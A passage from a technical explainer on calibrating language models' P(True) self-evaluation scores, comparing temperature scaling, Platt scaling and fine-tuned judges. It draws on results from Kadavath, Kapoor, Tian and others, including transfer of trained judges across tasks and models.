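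"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" compares RLHF's effect on calibration with an earlier finding on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. If RLHF does act like a lower temperature, dividing the logits by the right T reverses the effect. The paper also warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair. That warning matters more now that many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked.

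The experiment doesn't appear to have included P(True) on the models' own answers. The paper presents it before the work on sampled answers, and Kadavath and colleagues say they otherwise studied only base models. So the experiment shows that adjusting the temperature can correct some of an RLHF model's probabilities, but not that it corrects P(True).

A more recent test is closer in form, because the models give verdicts, though on other people's text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measures how well calibrated language models are as content moderators. It fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the data and measured the ECE on the other half, repeating this 20 times:

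| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |

These are large corrections. At T = 8.1, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.62. The fitted temperatures barely varied between splits, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, but both halves of each split came from the same benchmarks, so we can't infer from this stability whether the same temperatures would suit a new kind of content.

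### Adding an intercept

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one:

corrected P(True) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

The slope a multiplies the log-odds, and the intercept b shifts them all by the same amount. With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1 ÷ a. Fitting a and b is an ordinary logistic regression, with the log-odds as the input and the right/wrong label as the outcome.

Suppose that half of a model's answers have log-odds of 3 and the other half have log-odds of 1. The model is too confident in both groups, and in the second it is right only 40 per cent of the time:

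| Log-odds | Share right | Uncorrected score | Best temperature (T = 4.9) | Platt scaling (a = 0.63, b = −1.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from 0.29 to 0.10 but can't get the second group below 0.5. The best temperature leaves this group's score too high and makes the first group's too low. Platt scaling gets both groups' scores right. It also changes which answers pass a threshold, because an uncorrected score of 0.84 becomes 0.5. A program that accepts everything above 0.5 would accept all the answers before the correction but only the better half after it.

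Correcting the shift towards "True" in tuned models requires an intercept. Gemma 3 4B, for example, labelled most of the options true when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented them as its own answers. An extremely high temperature would bring every score near 0.5, but the ECE would still be about 0.25 because only a quarter of the options are right. An intercept could bring the average score down to a quarter, though it couldn't make the scores better at separating right options from wrong ones.

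Platt scaling preserves the ranking of answers when the slope a is positive and reverses it when a is negative. A fit would probably produce a negative slope for TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, where P(True) tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

The temperature can also vary, as in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024). If T differs between answers, the ranking can change, but a two-way score still can't cross 0.5, because every temperature is positive. The paper fits its method on general instruction data instead of labelled answers from each task, and takes its confidence from the tokens of the answer, so its results don't carry over directly to P(True).

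### What the labelled answers have to match

Fitting one or two numbers takes some labelled data, though not much. If only 100 of the labelled answers in the example had log-odds of 1, their observed accuracy could easily fall anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent by chance. With 1,000 such answers, the range would be about 37 to 43 per cent.

The labelled answers should come from the same model and the same true/false prompt, since changing either can change the scores. They should also be about as likely to be right as the answers that the program will judge later. Suppose that 70 per cent of the labelled answers are right, but the model then moves to harder questions and gets only 40 per cent right. If right answers still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of every answer being right by

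(0.4 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.29

An answer with a corrected score of 0.70 then has only a 0.40 chance of being right. Under the same assumption, adding log 0.29, or −1.25, to the intercept corrects this. That requires an estimate of the new accuracy but no new fit. Solved examples in the prompt, which improved calibration in 2022, can go out of date in the same way.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares temperature scaling with methods that retrain the model. It treats matched data as the best case and has a separate test of transfer to a different domain, with free-text answers.

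### Ten verdicts that all agree

In Tian and colleagues' 2023 experiments, temperature scaling barely improved the calibration of ChatGPT's P(True). On SciQ, it lowered the ECE from 0.312 to 0.309. For label probability, which counts sampled answers instead of verdicts, the ECE fell from 0.256 to 0.180.

A likely cause, which they didn't test, is that many of their scores were exactly 0 or 1 because all ten sampled verdicts agreed. The log-odds of such a score are infinite, so dividing them by 2.5 leaves the score unchanged.

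If the underlying probability of "True" is 0.98, ten sampled verdicts will all be "True" 82 per cent of the time. Temperature scaling at T = 2.5 would correct the token probability of 0.98 to 0.83, but it can't change the estimate of 1 that ten unanimous verdicts give. Ten sampled answers to a question probably disagree more often than ten verdicts on one answer, so scaling could correct label probability more often.

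The program can avoid this by adding one imaginary "True" and one imaginary "False" to every count. Ten out of ten then becomes 11 out of 12, or 0.92, which a temperature of 2.5 lowers to 0.72. The program could also calculate what share of labelled answers with ten "True" verdicts were right, and use that share as the score. Neither method recovers the finer differences that ten samples miss.

The 2022 and 2023 results are therefore compatible. A temperature might have improved the calibration of ChatGPT's P(True), but nobody could check because its token probabilities were not available.

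### Training the judgement itself

Improving the ranking requires changing how the model judges its answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes preference-tuned models to repair their calibration in general. A more direct approach is to train a model on the true/false question, using its own answers, each labelled correct or incorrect.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, to judge whether their own answers were correct. The models first answered questions from 16 datasets, which gave about 20,000 graded answers. Another language model graded the answers to open-ended questions, and the researchers checked its grading against human graders. The fine-tuned judgement is P(True) with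 different tokens, "i" for no and "ii" for yes.

They used LoRA, whose small set of added weights is called an adapter. The training loss had two parts:

loss = −log p(correct verdict) + λ × (divergence from the original model's predictions)

where λ sets the strength of the second part. Averaged over the six models, leaving out the divergence term gave an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.702. Including it gave 0.108 and 0.716. The term therefore improved calibration far more than ranking. One plausible reason is that a model can memorise much of a small training set, and then lowers its loss by pushing its verdicts towards 0 and 1.

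Fine-tuning gave clearly better ECE and AUROC than the untrained true/false score. On open-ended exam questions, even the best model's untrained scores ranked answers far less well than the scores of the weakest fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B. Kapoor and colleagues fitted a temperature to every method before comparing ECEs on MMLU, so the untrained score's worse ECE isn't due merely to the lack of one. However, they fitted no intercept, which could have shifted all the scores down, and the models got at best about half of the open-ended questions right. Some of the gain in ECE may therefore come from learning how often answers are right, which Platt scaling could do with less compute. Learning that rate can't explain the gain in AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked.

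Training on about 1,000 labelled answers was enough to beat the untrained score, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Performance kept improving with more data, but each extra example helped less after about 5,000. Kapoor and colleagues also tested a probe, a small network that predicts correctness from the unchanged model's internal activations. The probe did well on multiple-choice questions, but the full method did much better on open-ended ones.

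A very similar method worked less well in *Do Language Models know what they know?*, an undated post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research. The post describes training an adapter for a Phi-4 model on about 20,000 graded answers and reading the probabilities of the letters A and B. The preliminary results were "not substantially better than baselines". At least one difference in the method could matter. The training set kept only answers on which three automatic graders agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but probably leaves out many borderline answers. This is a single informal result, but it is a reason not to assume that every newer model will gain as much as Llama 2 and Mistral did.

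### Transfer to new subjects and tasks

A trained judge is much more useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. Kapoor and colleagues' training set contained almost no social science, yet the scores were about as good on social science questions as on other subjects. Models trained on multiple-choice questions could also judge open-ended answers, and models trained on open-ended questions could judge multiple-choice answers, though the first kind of transfer was harder. When a question had no known answer, the trained models gave lower scores to answers than the untrained models did.

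The 2022 paper has more detailed figures on transfer, but for P(IK), which predicts success before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of their 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions:

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
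| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that ranking can transfer even when calibration doesn't. The model trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the model that had seen arithmetic. Platt scaling fitted on a few labelled sums would probably close much of that gap. On Lambada, the trivia-trained model scored nearly every question too low, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Adjusting the intercept could correct the average score, but with an AUROC of 0.606, the model would still be poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

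Neither version was trained on GSM8k. The one with more varied training still did better on it, although it went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. This fits the broader transfer that Kapoor and colleagues found with 16 datasets. Variety in the training questions seems to matter a good deal, and may matter more than their number.

### Self-evaluation or a separate classifier

Temperature and Platt scaling adjust the score without changing the model's judgement, so the result is still self-evaluation. It is less clear whether this is true of fine-tuning. In the method of Kapoor and colleagues, one set of weights answers the question and a modified set judges the answer. The two sets are nearly all shared, and the score still comes from a verdict token. But the judge could have learned how to grade answers in general, and nothing specific to the model itself.

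One of their experiments tested whether the judge needs to see the answer. They kept each question and its label but replaced the model's answer with a wrong option, so training could only teach the judge which questions the model tends to get wrong. This judge did about as well as the probe, though significantly worse than one trained on the real answers. A good part of what a trained judge learns is therefore how hard the question is, as in P(IK).

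They also found that Mistral 7B, after training, ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B ranked its own. They conclude that these scores are probably not specific to one model. If so, an open model could judge the answers of a commercial model whose token probabilities are hidden. But Mistral may be the stronger model, and stronger models were already known to be better judges of other models' answers. The comparison can't rule out that Llama has some knowledge of its own weaknesses that Mistral lacks.

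Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, of roughly equal ability but with different pretraining data. On trivia questions only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's P(IK) therefore partly reflected its own abilities, but the differences are only about 6 points.

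They then trained each model to predict the other's successes. For predicting B, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For predicting A, both starting points gave 0.863. Self-knowledge thus helped slightly in predicting B and not at all in predicting A, and most of what the models learned would have worked equally well for judging another model.

If the adapter for a fine-tuned P(True) is switched on only for judging, it is safest to treat P(True) as a separate classifier. It needs its own tests whenever the answering model or the type of question changes. It also can't reuse the cached results from generating the original answer, because different weights produced those results.

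Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that answers and judges with the same weights. But training it to judge also changes how it answers, so some labels come to describe answers it would no longer give. Someone then has to keep sampling and grading new answers during training.
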